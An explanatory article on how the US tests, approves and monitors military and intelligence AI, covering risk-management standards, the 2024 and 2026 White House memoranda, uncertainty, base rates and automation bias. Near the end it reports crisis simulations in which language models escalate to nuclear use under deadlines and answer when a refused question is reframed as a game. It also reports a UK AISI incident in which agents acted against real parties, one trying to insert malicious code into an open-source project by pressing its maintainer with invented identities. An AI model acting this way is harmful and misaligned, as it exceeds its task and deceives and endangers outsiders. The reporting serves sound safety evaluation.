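# Risk control for AI in national security: testing, approving and monitoring systems whose behaviour is uncertain

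## What a risk-control regime for military and security AI is

A risk-control regime is the set of laws, policies, offices and procedures a state uses to find, limit and accept the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) that its armed forces and intelligence services use. In the United States, where the public record is fullest, the regime consists of presidential memoranda, a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, older safety standards for military equipment, and the test offices and senior officials who apply them. (The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Some of these parts predate modern AI by decades, but the White House replaced its main memorandum on the subject in June 2026, less than two years after issuing it.

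### The four steps of risk management

Armed forces have long handled dangerous equipment in four steps. Engineers find the hazards, meaning the ways in which the equipment could do harm. They assess how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. They limit the risk by redesigning the equipment, adding safeguards, training its users or restricting where it may operate. Some risk always remains, and a named official then either accepts this residual risk or keeps the equipment out of service.

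The Pentagon's version of the method is a standard called MIL-STD-882E. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, engineers following the standard eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk where they cannot, and separate Pentagon instructions determine which officials may accept the remaining risk. The standard covers software as well as hardware, and engineers must also use it to assess the hazards of AI and autonomy. The Department of Defense's engineering office still considers it imperative to develop the method further, given the "coming influx of autonomous systems".

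A hypothetical program that marks military vehicles in drone video illustrates the steps. The program draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle, and a human operator reviews each box and decides whether to report a target or dismiss the mark. The program is not connected to a weapon. Its developers trained it on hand-labelled video, most of it shot over desert in daylight. Similar systems exist. The Associated Press article *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gave software that scans aerial imagery for targets as its example of military AI.

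For the hypothetical program, the hazards include missing a tank and marking a farm lorry as a troop carrier. A missed tank may kill soldiers who drive into its range. A false mark does harm only if the operator believes it, so a commander might require confirmation from another sensor before any strike. Someone senior would also have to sign a statement that missing, say, five vehicles in every hundred is tolerable for reconnaissance over desert.

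### Why AI strains the steps

The first difficulty is identifying the hazards, because engineers cannot estimate the probability of failures they have not identified. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. The hypothetical program instead learned its rule for telling a tank from a tractor through training, which adjusted a very large number of internal values until the boxes mostly matched the labels. That rule may rest on something irrelevant, such as the tracks that tanks leave in sand. The US standards agency NIST warns in its framework for managing AI risk that training data may also change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and that this can alter how a system works in ways that are hard to understand.

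Assessing a system also requires knowing what it will be used for, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, anticipated that a shared, multi-purpose AI capability might take over many functions that separate purpose-built tools had served. The same model could then summarise leave rules in one office and rank targets in another. An error that would only waste time in the first office could kill people in the second, and tests on summarising leave rules would be little evidence that the model ranks targets reliably. A flaw in the shared model would also reach every user at once.

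The software may also change after the official has signed. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange deliveries so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. But under the existing rule for weapons, a weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These requirements conflict when a weapon contains a frequently updated model. If a new version arrives every month and a proper test takes three months, the military must either skip updates or run software whose residual risk nobody has assessed.

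Many safeguards rely on a person checking the output, but NIST cautions that people may assume AI works well in all settings or see it as more objective than humans. In the hypothetical case, the operator is the main protection against a false mark. An operator who has seen two hundred correct marks in a row may not check the next one carefully.

### The kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes, contrary to a number of news reports. The Pentagon distinguishes them from semi-autonomous weapons, such as certain guided missiles, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also has a category for weapons whose operator can watch and halt an engagement.

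Decision-support systems, such as the hypothetical vehicle-marking program, rank options, recommend actions or summarise information for a person who makes the decision. Intelligence services use similar software to sift and translate intercepted messages and to compare images. Errors in this intelligence software seldom kill anyone directly, but they mislead analysts or expose people to unlawful surveillance. Cyber tools look for flaws in computer networks to repair or exploit. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

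Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, span these categories. So do agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. One project in the Department of War's strategy, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. Another, Agent Network, covers agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In May 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on its newest memorandum, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on classified networks.

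The categories describe a system's role more than its code, and the roles overlap. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal forum Just Security, includes the complaint that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which risks dangerous oversights in deployment. The hypothetical program can change roles without any change to its code. It is decision support when the operator has ten minutes to study each box, but an operator with two seconds and a button wired to a missile has barely any choice left.

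### Risks of using AI, and the risk of going without

In NSM-25, the White House listed nine risks that agencies had to monitor when they used AI. Three are harms in themselves: danger to life and property, loss of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Four make harm more likely: operators who do not understand a system's limits, gaps in documentation, weak accountability, and poor performance when a system works outside the scope of its training. The remaining two are leaks of sensitive training data and deliberate manipulation by foreign states or other malicious actors.

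The hypothetical program could produce most of these. If an operator believes a false mark, the result can be a wrongful strike on civilians. An enemy can attack the program itself by painting vehicles so that it overlooks them. Much the same software, retrained on private cars and used over a city at home, becomes a tool of unlawful surveillance. Escalation is not listed separately among the nine, but it would follow if software misclassified a military exercise as preparations to attack and a government responded before its leaders had time to check.

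A state also runs a risk by not using AI, because an opponent that uses it may find targets sooner or build cheaper weapons in larger numbers. Under President Biden, the White House warned in NSM-25 that a government slow to adopt AI "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". The Department of War's strategy under President Trump treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. He concluded from Ukraine that armed forces need a system built for adaptation more than they need any one type of drone, as reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is still a plan, and a new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. Its organisers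 aim to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The two kinds of risk are hard to put on one scale. A test team can count a program's false marks, but nobody can count the battles a state would lose without the program. That number depends on what the state's opponents have built and how they would use it, which intelligence services can only estimate. Adopting the program also does not by itself remove the danger of losing. If the hypothetical program misses four vehicles in ten over snow, a brigade that relies on it in winter has taken on the risks of using AI and still lacks the capability.

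### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The US rules began with weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its list of possible causes, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, included human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks, but not training data. The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023.

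In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, not only weapons, in and out of combat. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had worked on them for 15 months. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" includes having "explicit, well-defined uses" and being tested within them, a condition that suits the hypothetical vehicle-marking program much better than a general-purpose model. The principles did not make any office responsible for putting them into practice. The Pentagon assigned that work in June 2022, in a responsible-AI strategy and implementation plan.

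NSM-25 followed in October 2024. It covered the intelligence agencies and other departments with national security systems as well as the Pentagon, and it called for a framework that would prohibit some uses of AI and require minimum safeguards for others. The January 2026 strategy shifted the emphasis to speed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which now sets the general policy.

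### NSPM-11's pillars and properties

NSPM-11 has four policy pillars. *Adoption* means making frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. *Adaptation* means starting from commercial or open-source AI and customising it or building in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. *Assurance* requires agencies to test their AI, ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and prevent suppliers from disabling or altering it without approval. *Accountability* prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

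Commentators disagree about how much restraint NSPM-11 contains. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses its assurances on constitutional rights as "lip service". According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The texts of the memoranda support this account. NSM-25 prescribed minimum practices for high-impact uses, such as checks on data quality and continued monitoring. NSPM-11 contains a general duty to test and leaves the detail to policies that agencies were to write afterwards,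 so the strength of its safeguards depends largely on those policies.

The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct it when necessary.

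A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose an army requires the hypothetical program to find 90 of every 100 military vehicles in the desert in daylight. In tests it finds 95, so it is reliable under those conditions, but in snow it finds only 60, so it is not robust. A second program that finds 75 in both desert and snow is robust but unreliable, because it never meets the requirement. An army that expected to fight only in the desert would choose the first program, while one that did not know where it would fight might prefer the second, because it could plan for a consistent weakness.

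Now suppose the commander wants the program to mark only air-defence vehicles. If the developers can make that change in an afternoon, the program is steerable. If it takes months of retraining, the program is hardly steerable, even if it does its old task very well. The term fits general-purpose models more naturally, since their developers can shape a wide range of behaviour through training and written instructions, whereas a narrow image classifier can be given few different objectives.

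Accuracy does not guarantee controllability either. A version of the program that keeps no record of its marks and has no off switch could pass every accuracy test, but if it later began to mark tractors, the unit could not spot the pattern or stop it. A version with full logs and a working switch might still miss half the vehicles. The 2020 principles require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves. The newer definition in NSPM-11 is less exact, leaving open what the corrective action is and how fast it must come. A minute's delay may be harmless when the program is marking drone video on an operator's screen, but if a weapon fires within seconds of finding a target, monitoring may reveal an error only after it has happened.

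None of the four definitions contains a number. Someone has to decide what is "required", which conditions are "given" and what level of performance counts as maintained, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same program without either misreading the memorandum. Robustness is the hardest of the four to establish. Testers can film vehicles in snow, smoke and dusk, but the definition also covers conditions the system was not designed for, and no test programme can sample all of those.

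## Deciding which systems to cover and how strictly

An agency can test or restrict only the software it knows it is using, so the first step is to list its uses of AI. Each use, meaning one system doing one job for one group of people, naturally gets its own entry. A language model that drafts letters in a personnel office and also sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence unit needs two entries. A useful entry names the task, the decision the output informs, the model and version, and the official responsible for the use.

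These lists go out of date quickly. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Much of the military's use is routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives as examples predicting when equipment will need maintenance, analysing intelligence data, supporting planners and matching staff to jobs by skill. An agency that put all of these systems through the checks it applies to a missile would delay harmless tools and tie up the testers it needs for dangerous ones, so it has to decide which systems need the strictest checks.

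The size of the possible harm matters most, but it isn't enough on its own to sort systems into tiers. It also matters whether a mistake can be undone, as a wrong order for tyres can be and a missile strike can't. Other factors are the system's speed and the number of human decisions between its output and a shot, an arrest or a search. These factors can conflict. A tool that proposes names for a watchlist works slowly and far from any weapon, yet a person it wrongly lists may lose a job or a visa without learning why. Averaging the scores would hide that harm, which is a reason to set a system's tier by its worst score.

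### The October 2024 framework

The Biden White House turned this kind of sorting into rules in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued under NSM-25. The rules applied to AI used as part of a national security system. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises that legal term as covering government information systems that involve intelligence, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. A separate memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covered AI elsewhere in government.

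Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things. Six concerned individuals:

- profiling, targeting or tracking people "based solely on their exercise of rights" that US law protects
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging people for traits such as race, sex or religion
- detecting someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
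- inferring traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status

The other three concerned war and intelligence. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning readers. They also could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

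Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. Two prohibited only what was already unlawful, and the one on casualty estimates let an agency go ahead if it tested properly and kept trained staff in charge.

Below the bans came high-impact uses, in which the AI's output was "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, national security, civil liberties or safety. Agencies had to presume high impact where AI controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

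- identifying or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job or rights
- determining immigration status
- designing or handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons
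- operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without oversight in risky ways, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure
- producing finished intelligence with AI as the sole means
- anything on OMB's civilian list, if it happened in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration

Immigration and intelligence reports appeared on both lists. AI that influenced an immigration decision was high-impact, and AI that made the final decision was forbidden. Department heads could add categories but had to publish an unclassified list of their additions. AI that significantly influenced the hiring, promotion or medical diagnosis of government staff was subject to extra rules, including a requirement to notify anyone who received an adverse decision.

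Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefit and possible failures, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency had to check the data, test the system in a realistic setting, and train operators in how the system was likely to fail. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system, though only "to the extent practicable". The agency then had to monitor the system and conduct periodic human reviews. It could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

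An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, after finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer could not delegate that power and had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The waiver clause covered these practices but not the nine bans. Agencies also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, including those under waiver, and the Pentagon and the intelligence community had to publish their total number of waivers.

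### The replacement policy and its civilian model

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in June 2026, which ended the framework. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems, with reporting requirements. The policy is to be as consistent as possible with the civilian memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due on the same date.

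No such policy was public by early December 2026, though one may exist. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described a different Trump administration framework, for reviewing AI models, that the government had not released by mid-October. In the meantime, agencies have NSPM-11's general duties, the weapons directive and their own older policies, which they need not update until the new guidance arrives. The changeover has been untidy. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment guide from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), still listed the 2024 framework as a resource after Trump had rescinded it.

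The committee mainly handles cybersecurity. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established it with four members, who act through three chief information officers and a senior official of the National Security Agency. Agencies must obey its directives. Its members and named advisers include no privacy or civil-liberties officials, whereas the 2024 framework required such officials on each agency's AI board. NSPM-12 requires a yearly inventory only of national security systems, so an agency could comply by counting the system that hosts a shared language model once, however many jobs the model does.

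M-25-21 is therefore the best public guide to what the new policy might contain. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defined AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. Agencies must follow seven practices for such uses:

1. Test the system before deployment.
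2. Complete a written impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train and assess the operators.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment includes comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document all this, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Waivers resemble those of 2024, except that agencies must normally publish a summary of each one. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually.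 Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories back to the Biden administration, before the memorandum.

Copying the civilian rules into national security would leave large gaps. M-25-21 has no list of forbidden uses. It exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact practices and the Pentagon from listing individual uses, so the drafters would have to drop both exemptions for the new policy to do much. Appeals can work for someone who has lost a benefit, but hardly for the target of a secret wiretap or an airstrike. The civilian list of high-impact uses is the better fit in one respect, because it includes attacks and active defence that could seriously injure people among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The 2024 framework applied the civilian list only to uses with a domestic, US-person or immigration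 connection, so a targeting aid over a foreign battlefield did not automatically count.

### The dispute over the removed safeguards

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) claims that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. It names no project that the old rules delayed. The complaint about ideology may refer to the framework's instruction that chief AI officers promote "equity and inclusion", or to its checks for uneven performance across demographic groups. But most of the required practices were ordinary engineering precautions, and the same administration requires civilian agencies to follow many of them under M-25-21.

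Evidence also had little time to build up. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the framework to 24 October 2024. Agencies had 180 days to start following the minimum practices, so these were binding for a little over 13 months before Trump rescinded them. Waiver numbers would be a reasonable first test of the White House's claim, since agencies could seek a waiver when a safeguard obstructed critical operations, but neither the White House nor its critics cite any.

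EPIC objects that the administration removed concrete steps and put nothing comparable in their place. It also notes that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections extend to noncitizens who count as US persons. Judging by the public text, EPIC is right about the missing steps, but it is harder to judge how much protection has been lost. The bans on unlawful discrimination and unlawful suppression of speech restated limits that still apply without them. The requirement to label AI-only intelligence reports and the condition on casualty estimates did more than restate existing limits, and unless another rule covers them, agencies no longer have to follow either.

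Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations give mixed assessments. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change and welcomes the emphasis on a human chain of command, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, approves of making assurance a term of contracts and building government test facilities, but wants Congress to write the main elements into law. Some duties are already in statute, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act, some of which require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its own use of AI.

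Other responses were even more favourable. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed NSPM-11 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets it and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution. Klare's and EPIC's seemingly opposed views can both be correct, because Klare compares the June directives with the free hand that Trump gave technology firms in 2025, while EPIC compares them with Biden's rules.

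### Sorting five systems

The table applies the 2024 categories to five hypothetical systems, since no public successor exists to apply.

| Hypothetical system | Serious error | Can anyone undo it? | Time to step in | Treatment under the 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics forecaster | Units run short of spare parts | Usually, by reordering | Days | Normally below high-impact |
| Intelligence summariser | A report misleads a decision-maker | Until someone acts on it | Minutes to days | Depends on how analysts use it |
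| Vehicle-marking program | A false mark contributes to a strike on civilians | No | Seconds to minutes | High-impact if the marks are a principal basis for strikes |
| Cyber agent | Malicious code spreads beyond its target | Partly, at great cost | Seconds or less | High-impact if it spreads or rewrites code unsupervised |
| Autonomous interceptor | It shoots down a friendly aircraft | No | Seconds or less | Outside the framework; Directive 3000.09 applies |

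The logistics forecaster is easy to classify, at least in peacetime. If the agency began using it to allocate blood among field hospitals, a shortage could kill people, and the agency would have to apply stricter controls.

The summariser could fall into any tier, depending on its use. If an analyst also reads the original messages and writes the report, the use is ordinary. It becomes high-impact if the software alone produces finished intelligence, or if its output helps to label a person a terrorist suspect. The rules forbade sending out its text without a warning that AI alone had produced it.

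Whether the vehicle-marking program is covered depends on whether its marks count as the "principal basis" for a strike. A commander who wants to avoid the paperwork can argue that the operator's judgement and the second sensor are the real basis, and that the marks merely help. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and an official who wants to exempt a use from a presumed category must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. A similar rule for military systems would make the commander's argument harder to win by default.

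When the framework ended, the rules probably loosened most for the cyber agent. The weapons directive still applies to the interceptor, but it does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so no public rule specific to such agents has replaced the framework. An agent that only scans the agency's own networks and proposes repairs for a person to approve would need much less strict controls, even if its code were nearly identical.

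### Sorting by technology, and missing a changed use

Sorting by technology instead, with language models in one tier and image classifiers in another, would put the analyst's summariser in the same tier as the office letter-writer. It is quicker, since an agency can read the type of software off a contract, but it can also miss simple tools. Under M-25-21 no system is too simple to count as AI, so the memorandum covers a small statistical model that scores suspects. But it excludes software that follows only human-written rules, and its definition of an AI system omits common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A hand-written formula that ranked the same suspects would therefore not be covered, even though the people on the list would be no safer. The inventory should still record each system's technology, because an agency that finds a flaw in one model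 needs to know every use that depends on it.

The other common error is to classify a tool correctly and never review that decision. Suppose the officers who estimate civilian casualties start using the hypothetical vehicle-marking program and count every vehicle it leaves unmarked as civilian. The code and its accuracy at finding tanks haven't changed, but each farm lorry it wrongly marks is now also left out of the civilian count, which makes a strike look safer than it is. The 2024 framework would have forbidden this new use without rigorous testing for it and oversight by trained staff.

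M-25-21 covers such cases by defining a "significant modification" to include a significant change in a system's context, scope or purpose, as well as changes to the software. Agencies must set requirements for reassessing a high-impact system after such a modification. That works only if someone reports the change, and the casualty officers may not think they have modified anything. An annual inventory of uses could find the new practice up to a year late. The inventory that NSPM-12 requires could miss it altogether, because the number of systems has not changed.

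## Identifying why a system's behaviour is uncertain

Repeating the hypothetical vehicle-marking program's old tests could not show the casualty officers how well it does its new job. An agency needs to know why it is uncertain about a system before it spends money on reducing that uncertainty.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose testers show the hypothetical program 100 military vehicles in desert daylight and it finds 95. In a second hundred, filmed in the same conditions, it might find 93 or 97. This is chance variation, and testers can estimate the detection rate more precisely by running more trials. After 10,000 vehicles, they would know the rate to within about half a percentage point. The program would still miss vehicles, but a commander can plan for a known miss rate.

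Those 10,000 results would reveal very little about snow. The uncertainty there is ignorance of how the program behaves in untested conditions, and another 10,000 desert trials would not reduce it. The extra trials could even mislead, since "95.0%" looks like better evidence than "about 95%" although neither figure applies to snow. Statisticians call chance variation aleatory uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Testers can reduce ignorance too, but only by filming vehicles in snow or finding out which features of an image the program relies on.

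A regime can measure the uncertainty or restrict the system to conditions in which the uncertainty has already been measured. If it can do neither, it has to treat the behaviour as unknown, assume that the system may fail, and limit the damage a failure could cause.

### Changed inputs and learned shortcuts

Training reduces a program's errors on the examples its developers supply. It doesn't check the program's output for images unlike those examples, but the program still produces one. The program may even give a wrong output a high confidence score, because the score typically reflects how much better an image fits one category than another. For example, a snow-covered lorry can fit "military vehicle" better than "civilian vehicle" while resembling nothing in the training video. A new camera, a higher flight path, a vehicle type that entered service last year or an enemy who deliberately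 alters the inputs can cause the same problem.

Testers can measure how foreseeable changes affect the program by filming in snow or with the new camera. The agency can then restrict the program to the conditions tested and add a separate check that warns operators when an image looks unfamiliar. The desert figure doesn't show how well the program will work in conditions that nobody foresaw, so the record should list its performance there as "unknown".

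Shortcuts that the program has learned, such as recognising tanks by their tracks, are harder to notice. Ordinary desert trials can't reveal this shortcut, because tanks and tracks always appear together. Testers have to separate them by showing the program a tank on tarmac and a set of tracks with no tank. This measures only the shortcut they suspected. Nobody can read the learned rule directly, so the program may have learned others, which is another reason to keep it within its tested conditions.

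### Rare targets and false alarms

A program can perform exactly as it did in testing and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the hypothetical program catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles, and that 1 vehicle in 100 in the area is a target. Among 10,000 vehicles there are 100 targets, of which the program flags 95. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 other vehicles, which is 495. Of its 590 flags, 95 are right, or about 16%. As a formula:

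share of flags that are right = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of vehicles that are targets. If half the vehicles are targets, as they might be in a test set assembled for convenience, 95% of the flags are right. If 1 in 10 are targets, 68% of the flags are right, and if 1 in 1,000 are, about 2% are right. A unit that moves from an armoured battle to a town full of farm traffic may go from mostly correct flags to mostly false ones, even if the program's error rates stay the same.

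Confirmation by a second sensor helps a good deal. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 78% of the flags confirmed by both would be right, but the system would catch 90% of targets instead of 95%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a tractor under a tarpaulin may look like a gun carrier to both sensors.

A unit can estimate and update the base rate, and the agency can require confirmation wherever targets are scarce. Rare failures are harder. A mistake that the program makes once in 10,000 images will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, and the training data may contain no example of whatever causes it. Testers can stage the rare events they think of, such as an ambulance travelling inside a military convoy, but the rest stay unknown.

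### Operators who follow or ignore the advice

When five flags in six are wrong, the accuracy of what gets reported depends heavily on the operator. An operator who accepts the flags will report hundreds of civilian vehicles as targets, while one who has dismissed twenty false flags in a row may dismiss a correct one. Psychologists call trusting a machine's advice too much "automation bias" and rejecting it without good reason "algorithm aversion".

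Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify the aircraft in ten images as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

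In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are based on all such trials, including the ones in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials. That figure overstates distrust, because Kahn and colleagues could not separate people who doubted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

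The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference among the public. This is encouraging about training, but it also means that labelling a system "tested" can increase reliance on it, even in conditions the tests never covered.

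The cadets were volunteers answering a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, and they had not spent a week watching the system get things right, which limits what we can learn from the study about a drone operator on a night shift. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The study also could not detect errors of omission, where a person overlooks something, such as a tank, because the machine raised no alarm. An agency can measure over-reliance in its own operators by inserting known errors into exercises. Until it has done so, it should not assume it knows how strong a safeguard the operator is.

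### Variable outputs and crisis simulations

A language model usually chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, so the same question can produce different recommendations. An agency can measure this variation by asking the question many times. But changing the question's wording, language or deadline may shift the whole range of answers, and repeating the original question won't reveal that shift.

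Deadlines had a large effect in an experiment reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which took 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options were described in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

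In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model. Its median peak score was 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, and the model crossed the tactical threshold in every game and won six of eight. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly concluded that it was cautious, and more tests of the same kind would have increased the evaluator's confidence in that conclusion. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

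The numbers are small, and Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war only by accident. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more drastic one, and this pushed two of the model's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

A model's behaviour can also depend on how a question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that put nine models in a nuclear crisis game and varied only the wording of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse in another.

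None of this gives an escalation rate for a real command. Payne's models made the decisions themselves and played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them risk-tolerant. A headquarters would more likely use a model to summarise reports or draft options, and officers would argue over the draft. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested. The sensitivity to framing does carry over, because a staff officer's prompt also has a wording, a language and often a deadline. An agency can measure how recommendations change when these vary, and bar the model from questions where its answers differ widely. It has to treat a model's behaviour in a real nuclear crisis as unknown, since nobody can run that trial.

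### Long tasks: the July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Agents add a source of uncertainty because each step starts from the result of the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, but they can also build on a false assumption for hours. A test of single steps would show neither tendency.

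The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, came across a serious case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. To measure the agents' full ability, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

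In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert and found no resulting harm. The internet connection was open, so the agents could act outside the exercise without breaking out of the isolated test environment, and none broke out.

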